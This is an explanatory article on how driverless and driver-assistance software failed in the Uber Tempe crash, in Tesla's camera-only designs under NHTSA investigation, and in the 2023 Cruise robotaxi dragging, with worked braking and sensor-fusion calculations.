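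Tracking an object does not require knowing its class. *Data collection from highways* (2026), a paper on counting vehicles in video, points out that the software linking detections over time works the same way wherever the detections come from. The paper's own detector finds moving blobs without a trained model. Driving is much harder than counting traffic, but clusters of lidar points could replace the blobs, and some designs add a separate check for solid obstacles of any kind.

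Discarding the history makes sense in one case, when the class changed because the tracker jumped from one object to another, such as from a parked car to a cyclist beside it. The old positions would then be misleading. But such a jump should also cause a sudden change in position or size, and software can test for that directly instead of treating every new label as a new object.

### One second without braking

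Many accounts of the crash, including *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety, state that emergency braking was off. This is true of Volvo's factory system. Uber's own software could brake hard, but its rules prevented it from doing so in this case.

The software defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. It responded with "action suppression", holding back braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. If the hazard was still there after the second and the car could avoid a collision within the two limits, the software braked as hard as those limits allowed. If the hazard remained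 but the car could not avoid a collision within them, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard only to make a collision less severe.

These rules worked badly together. An emergency was by definition already beyond the limits, and at 43 mph the car travelled about 19 metres during the one-second wait. After that, braking within the limits could not be enough unless the object moved away or a path around it appeared. In practice, the operator had to do any hard braking for a real obstacle that stayed in the way.

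Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Ladkin thought there were sound technical reasons for this, since a car that brakes hard where human drivers would not is likely to be hit from behind. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of these, so they only weakly support this concern. The agency accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable, but objected more to combining it with not braking when a crash was unavoidable.

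The software's failure to predict a collision earlier was probably a worse mistake than the suppression. It had already tracked Herzberg for 4.4 seconds without predicting a collision, and ordinary braking during most of that time would have prevented one. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and needed 27 to stop, even with full braking at once. By a rough calculation, braking immediately under Uber's jerk limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. Under the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph, which could have saved her life.

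### Two braking systems and no order of priority

The XC90 came with City Safety, Volvo's collision-warning and automatic braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritise one system's braking commands over the other's.

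The survey vessel in the worked example had a similar problem, with one program turning it away from the container and another steering it back. Uber avoided the conflict by turning one system off. Ladkin defended this choice up to a point, because anyone who runs two safety systems together has to analyse every combination of their states for dangerous interactions, which can be an enormous task. He added that the system left running is bound to handle some situations worse than the one switched off, and that Tempe was one of them.

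The evidence supports him. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with City Safety warning the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. At 1.4 seconds, the car was also going slightly faster than City Safety's stated limit for pedestrians, 43 mph. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, then repeated the situation on a closed course at the correct speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

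The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its functions. Uber's system had more sensors and detected Herzberg from twice as far away as Volvo's model did, but Volvo's simpler system would probably have done better here.

### What Uber changed, and how it tested the changes

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had changed most of the rules that contributed to the crash:

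| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking history after a change of class | Ignored | Used |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal | Possible goal of crossing the road |
| Response to an emergency | One second without braking | Immediate braking |
| Unavoidable collision | Alert and gradual slowing | Emergency braking to reduce the impact |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
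| Volvo's warning and braking | Off | On |
| People in the car | One operator | Two, with a camera that detects when the one driving looks away |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber later resolved the conflict with Volvo's system by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system has priority, depending on the circumstances, when both command the brakes.

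Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The company reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. According to Uber, the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

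Uber ran this simulation itself, and it offers limited reassurance. Uber's engineers had six months to work on the software after the crash, so the test repeated a case they already knew. The new version also contained other changes, and the published result does not separate their effects. Most importantly for unrecognised objects, the simulated car succeeded by recognising Herzberg. The simulation therefore gives little evidence of how the new software would handle an object it still could not classify, which is when keeping the tracking history would be most useful.

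The company also said that removing the suppression had not increased hard braking for false alarms. That is encouraging, but it applied to speeds of up to 25 mph. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops from 25 mph in about 9 metres. At 45 mph the software has to make decisions about objects much further away, where its measurements are worse, so false alarms could well be more common.

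### The probable cause

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was looking at her phone. She had been streaming a television show throughout the trip and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time.

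The NTSB also found that failures in Uber's safety management contributed to the crash. Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, overseen its operators ineffectively and lacked measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one. NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report* found that Uber's self-driving group had no formal safety plan and no safety manager. The final report also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

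The human-factors website Visual Expert objects that this list leaves out the driving software, which failed to identify Herzberg for more than four seconds. That is a fair criticism of the list, although the NTSB's findings do state that Uber had not adequately managed the software's inability to classify her and predict her path. The agency reasoned that software under development is expected to fail, so safety depends on the safeguards around it. That is sensible, but it should not excuse a failure that Uber could easily have foreseen. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, yet its software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

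Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, according to *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for AI systems. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported.

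## Tesla: removing radar to end disagreement, and detecting when cameras cannot see

Uber dealt with a conflict between two braking systems by switching one off, and Tesla did something similar with sensors. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), in May 2021 Tesla dropped the forward-facing radar that had worked alongside its cars' cameras, and in 2022 it dropped the ultrasonic sensors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a driver must supervise, now relies on cameras alone, so radar and cameras can no longer contradict each other. But no other sensor can take over when sun, fog or dust blinds the cameras, so the car has to detect in time that they cannot see.

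### Why car radars discount stationary objects

When a car travels at 31 metres a second (70 mph), its radar detects every stationary object straight ahead approaching at that speed, including bridges, signs and stopped lorries. A moving vehicle approaches at a different speed, so it stands out. The radar can tell a stopped lorry from a bridge only by measuring height, which older car radars did badly or not at all.

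The angles are small. Suppose the road is level and the underside of a bridge is 4.5 metres higher than the car's radar. To stop gently, at 3 metres per second squared, the car has to start braking 160 metres away, where the bridge is only 1.6° above the radar. The angle grows to nearly 4° at 69 metres, but by then only emergency braking would stop the car in time. If the road instead dips by 4.5 metres between the car and the bridge, the underside of the bridge is level with the radar.

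A car that passes 2,000 bridges and overhead signs a year and mistakes 1% of them for obstacles will brake for nothing 20 times a year, but its driver may go years without overlooking a stopped vehicle. Makers therefore programmed cars to discount radar returns from stationary objects unless the radar had earlier detected the object moving or the camera recognised it as a vehicle. NORAD made a similar compromise with its velocity gates, which discarded balloons along with birds.

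This type of filter can also discard a moving object. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's earlier driver-assistance system, drove at 74 mph into the side of a semitrailer that was turning across the highway. The Tesla's driver died. Like Herzberg, the trailer was crossing the radar's view, where movement barely changes the measured closing speed. An object moving at speed v and angle θ to the line of sight changes it by v cos θ, which is zero at 90°, so the trailer looked much like a fixed sign. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote afterwards that the radar tuned out anything that looked like an overhead sign, to avoid false braking. The camera did not make up for this. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky.

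The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system neither warned the driver nor braked. The agency attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the Tesla driver's inattention and overreliance on automation.

Tesla's first response was to give radar more influence. In September 2016 it announced software that could brake on radar alone, along with a database of places where its cars had repeatedly passed a harmless sign or bridge. The database can prevent false braking at a known bridge, but it does not help the radar recognise a lorry broken down under it.

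### Tesla's case for cameras alone

In April 2021, Musk wrote on Twitter that when radar and vision disagree, he would believe vision because it is much more precise. In messages that Electrek's editor later published, Musk also said that radar "actually reduces signal/noise" and that a car with only cameras would be safer than one with cameras and radar.

This is surprising, because a second measurement should improve an estimate. If two sensors have independent errors of typical size σ₁ and σ₂, and the software weights each measurement by 1/σ², the combined error is

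σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

which is smaller than either error alone. But the formula assumes that both sensors measured the same object. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 30 metres a second, and the camera estimates its speed with a typical error of 1 metre a second. The radar, with an error of 0.1, detects a stationary bridge, and the software attributes that reading to the car. The radar gets 100 times the camera's weight, so the combined speed is

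(1 × 30 + 100 × 0) / 101 ≈ 0.3 metres a second

and the Tesla brakes for a car that is travelling at motorway speed. The radar's high precision makes the mistake worse.

Tracking software can reject a reading that far from the expected one, but it still has to decide whether the stationary object is a bridge or a stopped vehicle. If the radar cannot measure height, only the camera can distinguish the two. This gives Tesla a good argument for removing radar. If a car brakes for a stationary radar return only after the camera confirms it, the radar adds no protection against stationary objects when the camera is blind, and it can still cause errors when the camera sees well.

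Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, showed recordings of such errors at a conference in June 2021. In one, the radar repeatedly lost a car that was braking hard and picked it up again as a new object, much as Uber's software kept restarting Herzberg's track. In another, the combined system slowed for a bridge. Tesla chose the recordings, so they show that these errors happened but not how often.

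Tesla gave a different reason for dropping ultrasonic sensors. It said that an occupancy network, which uses camera images to estimate which parts of the space around the car are filled, had longer range and could tell objects apart. Ultrasonic sensors do have a short range, but the replacement was not ready when Tesla removed them, since it temporarily withdrew parking assistance and its Summon feature from cars built without the sensors.

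### The case for a second kind of sensor

The benefit of a second sensor depends on the rule that combines the two. Suppose a camera misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm at 0.1% of harmless places, while a radar misses 5% and raises a false alarm at 1%. If their errors are independent, the simplest rules give:

| Rule | Misses, clear weather | False alarms, clear weather | Misses, camera blinded |
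|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Brake only if both report an obstacle | 5.95% | 0.001% | 100% |
| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 0.05% | 1.1% | 5% |

Tesla's argument for removing radar holds against a system that brakes only when both sensors agree. Such a system misses more obstacles than the camera alone and does no better in glare. Braking when either sensor detects an obstacle cuts misses by a factor of 20 in clear weather and still works in glare, but it causes 11 times as many false alarms as the camera alone.

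A designer can also vary the response, for example by braking hard when both sensors report an obstacle and slowing gently when only one does. Disagreement then calls for moderate caution, much as doubt does under the collision regulations at sea. The figures are invented, and real errors are not fully independent, because heavy rain affects both sensors to some extent. But low sun blinds a camera without affecting radar, and such differences are the main reason to have both. Researchers have measured the effects of losing a sensor in laboratory tests, which are described later.

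Musk partly conceded this in the same messages, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He defended Tesla's choice by saying that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor, who is openly critical of Tesla, pointed him to existing models and got no answer on that point. Electrek also reports that engineers had warned Musk that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes.

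Newer imaging radars measure height as well as direction, so they can tell a bridge from a lorry much earlier than the radars Tesla removed. They still need careful alignment and a rule for handling disagreements with the cameras. But Tesla's 2021 argument is much weaker against them, because the camera no longer has to confirm every stationary return.

### Unexpected braking after the change

Owners still reported false braking after Tesla removed radar, although complaints should have fallen if radar had been the main cause. In November 2021, owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars began to complain that their cars were slowing for no visible reason. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can order recalls, had 99 such complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an inquiry into 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected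 Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, counts about 25,900 affected vehicles after removing duplicates, or nearly 4% of the total. NHTSA identified no collisions.

At highway speed, the car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds brakes at about 3.4 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap between the cars shrinks by about 10 metres. At 70 mph, that gap starts at 63 metres for a driver following two seconds behind, but only 16 metres for one following half a second behind.

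Uber had suppressed emergency braking for one second partly because it feared false alarms. The Tesla complaints suggest that moderate false braking is less dangerous than Uber's precaution implied, although the complaints involved brief slowdowns, not full emergency stops.

In its only sentence on radar, NHTSA wrote that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. It did not describe this behaviour or say that the change of sensors had caused it, so the sentence is not a finding that removing radar caused the false braking. Complaints almost disappeared while the cars still had no radar, which could suggest that removing it was not the cause, but NHTSA did not draw that conclusion either.

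The timing would fit early camera-only software that braked too readily and later versions that did so less often. Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. But NHTSA noticed that complaints rose around a recall, the opening of its inquiry and news coverage, so the number of complaints partly reflects publicity. A comparison of false braking per mile in similar cars with and without radar would be much better evidence, but the closing document doesn't include one.

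The circumstances do not establish the cause either. Many drivers reported sunny weather and shadows on the road. Radar cannot detect a shadow, which suggests the cameras were at fault. But some shadows come from bridges, which radar can detect, so in a car that still had radar either sensor could have been responsible. False braking also occurs in other makes of vehicle. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers told US regulators that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves had triggered automatic braking.

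NHTSA closed the inquiry because the demonstrated danger to drivers was low, but said it had not ruled out a defect. The fall in complaints also measures only false alarms. Making the software less sensitive can reduce false braking, but the software may then miss more real obstacles.

### A monitor that depends on the cameras it checks

When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it also introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to warn the driver when the cameras cannot see well enough. Without it, the planner cannot distinguish an empty road from an image washed out by glare.

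NHTSA has asked Tesla for the training data, decision thresholds and error counts of two components, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. The request suggests that both are trained classifiers. If so, they have the same weakness as the software they check, because they may fail to recognise a type of fog or glare that was rare in their training data. They also have to detect bad images from the images alone, whereas a blocked radar can be detected when it disagrees with a working camera.

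NHTSA opened an inquiry into four crashes that happened after cars using FSD entered areas of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one of them, on 28 November 2023, the car killed a pedestrian. The agency later raised its count to nine crashes (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek describes this stage as the last before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

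In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes with missing or late warnings in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Whether radar would have helped depends partly on whether those vehicles were moving, which NHTSA does not say. Even an older radar tracks a moving vehicle through fog fairly well, but it might have filtered out a stopped one.

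Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. It estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weak claim, because an earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it, and even by Tesla's estimate the other six would probably have happened the same way. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The agency also believed that Tesla may have reported too few crashes because of gaps in its data.

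In April 2025 Tesla announced a separate remedy for glare called "direct photon counting", in which the software works from the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. Tesla said this eliminated the degradation that glare causes. It could well recover detail that image processing throws away, but it should help much less with thick fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

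### What the regulator asked Tesla to measure

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, turns "did the system warn in time?" into quantities that someone can check. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, NHTSA asked for the time between:

- the obscuring condition coming into view and the system recognising it
- recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage
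- first detection and any alert to the driver
- the alert and disengagement

It also asked whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

The car keeps moving during these intervals. If the system takes t₁ seconds to recognise the problem and t₂ to alert the driver, and the driver takes t₃ to react, a car travelling at speed v covers v(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) before it starts to brake. Suppose glare blinds the cameras of a car travelling at 29 metres a second (65 mph) when a stopped vehicle is 150 metres ahead. The system takes two seconds to recognise the glare and alert the driver, who takes two more to look up and start braking. By then the car has covered 116 metres. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs another 60 metres to stop but has only 34, so it hits the vehicle at about 43 mph.

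Now suppose the car starts slowing at 3 metres per second squared when it issues the alert. When the driver brakes two seconds later, the speed has fallen to 23 metres per second and 40 metres remain. The car needs 38 metres to stop, so it stops just in time. With an alert alone, the car stays at full speed while the driver works out what is wrong, so NHTSA's question about what the car does before it disengages matters at least as much as the question about the warning.

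In the letter, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect an object and, separately, the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The detection distance limits the car's safe speed even for objects the car cannot classify, as in the earlier fog example. NHTSA also asks for mileage by driving mode for each month since July 2024, which is needed to calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes.

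NHTSA also asked which updates since April 2023 had reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they had changed the number of missed detections. It asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Frequent chimes can teach drivers to ignore them, so a quieter alert is not necessarily a mistake. But a driver who is looking away probably won't notice a silent yellow message.

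The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had given NHTSA earlier. The agency wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek thinks it almost certainly contains a Tesla analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. That is plausible, but the contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence.

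NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of Tesla's 24 answers from 12 August to 23 September, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. The answers on time intervals and detection distances were still due in August.

The public may never see the figures. In August 2025 Tesla requested confidential treatment for all of an earlier response, so no public version was available, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which covers data on eight incidents, that publication would reveal how its software works and help competitors. That is a legitimate interest, but withholding the data leaves outsiders unable to check whether the monitor has improved.

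A prompt warning helps only if the driver can respond. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, marked with cones and flares, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators had not confirmed whether FSD was active or whether poor visibility played any part.

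The next month Tesla began releasing FSD version 15. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which list a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, better detection of small animals, debris and chains, and less strict driver monitoring in the higher-speed driving profiles. If the software fails less often, drivers will have less practice at taking over, and looser monitoring could make them slower to do so when the cameras fail.

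### Summon: low speed and blocked cameras

Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature has a simpler version of the same problem. The owner stands outside the car and uses a phone to summon it across a car park. NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) opened an inquiry into these crashes, including some in which the person had too little time to react. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) closed the inquiry on 3 April 2026 and lists 159 incidents and 97 crashes among about 2.6 million cars. Nobody was hurt, and well under 1% of the millions of sessions led to an incident.

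The cars mostly hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards, typically early in a session. The camera's limited view over the bonnet may explain some of the bollard crashes. If a windscreen camera is 1.4 metres high and 1.8 metres behind the front of the car, and the bonnet's front edge is 0.8 metres high, the camera's lowest line of sight drops by a third of a metre for every metre forward. It therefore passes over a half-metre bollard less than 0.9 metres from the bumper. A car that has just driven up to the bollard can store its position, but one that starts from a parking space may never have detected it. Ultrasonic sensors suit this range, although they also have blind spots. NHTSA did not compare cars with and without them, so its figures cannot show whether removing them caused any of these crashes.

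In two crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. Summon did not detect the blockage and drove into parked cars. The owners could see the obstructed picture in the app but did not stop their cars. Tesla released four software updates in January 2025 to detect blocked cameras, including two that reduced missed blockages from snow or condensation.

Two further updates addressed obstacles. After a car failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, Tesla upgraded its perception software on 6 February 2025 with what NHTSA calls a "high-fidelity occupancy determination network". On 20 November 2025 it added object detections from a separate neural network. In its account, NHTSA confirms both changes but gives no test results for either.

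With two networks, Tesla again has two sources that can disagree and needs a rule for combining them. The second network may detect an object that the first misses, but if both use the same cameras, snow on a lens affects both, and both then depend on the blockage detector. At walking pace, a blockage is fairly easy to handle because the car can stop until someone wipes the lens.

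## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: when the fallback manoeuvre caused the harm

A car that stops after hitting someone can still injure them if it soon moves again. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a side impact, and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

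Most of what the public knows about the car's software comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators, but blacked out many technical details. Exponent found no sign that a sensor, computer or other part had failed.

### From the crosswalk to the final stop

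The empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan beside it on the left. When the light turned green, both cars set off, and a woman started across the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

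The times below are Exponent's and start from the moment the robotaxi hit her. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, read the first two speeds from Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
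| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is 6.55 m short of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | Software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | Braking | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | First stop |
| 1.83 | Rising, to a peak of 7.7 mph | Pull-over begins |
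| 3.8 | Not published | Traction control reacts to a spinning wheel |
| 5.8 | Not published | Software registers a wheel fault and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop |

### Tracking before the impact

Cruise's software correctly classified this woman as a pedestrian 38 seconds before the robotaxi hit her and tracked her across the road, whereas Uber's never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. By 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths Cruise's software predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner compared each path only with the robotaxi's own and did not check whether two other road users might hit each other, so it did not slow the robotaxi in response to that risk.

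Within a second of the Nissan's impact, the software was tracking the pedestrian only intermittently. A person tumbling over a car roof probably looked little like the pedestrians in the training data. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. By then it had also detected "occupied space" ahead, meaning an object it could not reliably classify, and it braked in response. This was an improvement on Uber's software, which could also brake for an unclassified object but delayed braking for a second.

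The robotaxi began braking about half a second after she landed in the lane, by which time it had covered about 4.5 of the 6.55 metres. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only by requesting braking the moment she landed, which would have left the software no time to process the sensor data. A shorter delay might still have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

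### Why the software chose to pull over

After a collision, a separate part of the software decided whether the car should stop where it was or pull over. It based the decision on what the car had hit, where on the car the contact was and how severe the collision seemed. For this purpose, it treated everything, including unclassified objects, as a person unless it was a motor vehicle or other large object. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent classification made no difference to what the car did next.

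The system misjudged her position. She was so close to the car that only one raised leg, bent up and out towards the next lane, was in view of the lidar sensors. The collision detector relied on tracking data from just before contact, which placed her beside the car, so it recorded a side impact. The car therefore pulled over into the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

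Pulling over is a reasonable response to an ordinary side impact. Nobody is likely to be under the wheels, and a robotaxi left in a traffic lane blocks other vehicles, including ambulances. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) confirms that its cars pulled over after many kinds of collision. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. Koopman suggests that this pressure may explain why the car moved so quickly, although the published reports don't give that reason.

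The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane. Its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car might well have stayed where it was despite the mistake about the side impact.

When Cruise's software could not identify what the car had hit, it was designed to default to the worst case, a person. Cruise overlooked uncertainty about where that person was, so the software used its position estimate even though the estimate was poor. Defaulting to the worst case for position as well would have meant treating her as being under the car.

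### What the car's sensors recorded during the dragging

A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) infers that the software's training data had not included legs sticking out from under the car.

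The wheels provided evidence too. The anti-lock brakes activated when the left front wheel ran over her. Two seconds into the pull-over, her body resisted the car's movement enough to trigger traction control. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation differed so much from the others' that the software registered a fault, which stopped the car. Without that fault, the pull-over might have continued for up to 30 metres.

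Cruise sorted faults by severity into five "degraded states". In the mildest, the car kept working until the end of the day. For increasingly serious faults, it finished its trip under tighter limits, pulled over, or slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. In the most severe state, it stopped quickly in its lane. Engineers usually design graceful degradation this way, and it probably spared the woman worse injuries, but only by accident, because the software treated her body's resistance as a wheel problem.

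The car also stopped slowly. Koopman points out that this degraded state called for gradual slowing, although Exponent describes the stop as immediate. The car took three seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph, an average deceleration of little more than 1 metre per second squared. It would have stopped in less than one second if it had braked as hard as it did after first hitting her.

No part of the software combined the evidence that a pedestrian had disappeared from tracking a few metres away, that the car had hit something it treated as a person, and that a wheel had gone over an obstacle. Koopman recommends that software account for people it has lost track of, since a person who was beside the car a second ago is almost certainly still close by.

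### Would a human driver have done better?

Exponent assumed that an attentive human driver would need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, or at least 3.1 seconds in total. The robotaxi hit the woman 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

The sum slightly underestimates the time the driver had to react, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. By Exponent's stopping calculation, braking could begin as late as 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car's impact. A driver who reacted within about 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact could just have stopped in time. Most reaction times in the 2-to-3-second range are longer than that, so the conclusion still holds for most drivers.

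It is much less convincing for the software. Exponent wrote that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. At the moment of that impact, the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph, roughly 23 metres from where it would hit her. Even gentle braking, at 2 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in about 16 metres. The redactions make it impossible to tell whether Exponent had some other obstacle to braking in mind.

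Koopman argues that the comparison should start before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, yet the robotaxi more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she took to cross its lane. It had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. But the extra speed left less time to respond to anything unexpected, and a person stranded in front of moving traffic might well have run back.

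He also notices that Exponent's standard is inconsistent. Exponent accepts that the robotaxi could speed up towards a pedestrian because its predictions were good, yet says nobody could expect it to predict that two crossing paths would end in a collision. Some Cruise staff called such a scenario an "insane hypothetical". The scenario is certainly rare, but a pedestrian stuck between lanes is not, and a car can slow down for her without predicting exactly how she might get hurt.

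Exponent was unequivocal that an alert driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have gone on to pull over without finding out what it was.

### The recall

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems. In its recall report, the company described the defect as a risk that a car would pull over after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground. After searching its driving records and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in three and a half months and 100 million in just under three years.

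Cruise said that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The report does not explain how. The update may locate a person on the ground more accurately, or it may keep the car still whenever that location is uncertain. The second change would be much more useful in a crash that Cruise had not foreseen, but a successful replay of this crash does not show which change the company made.

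Cruise did not initially tell state regulators about the dragging. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) halted Cruise's commercial driverless service on 24 October, citing that omission and the danger of the pull-over. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) criticised the 15-day wait for a full account.

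### Stay put or pull over?

Engineers use "minimal risk condition" to mean the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it cannot continue driving. Koopman objects that the name overstates the safety of this state, since a stopped car is not necessarily in the safest available place and the manoeuvre to get there can hurt someone. He proposes that after a collision the car should wait for a remote operator before moving, and should not move until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone under the car.

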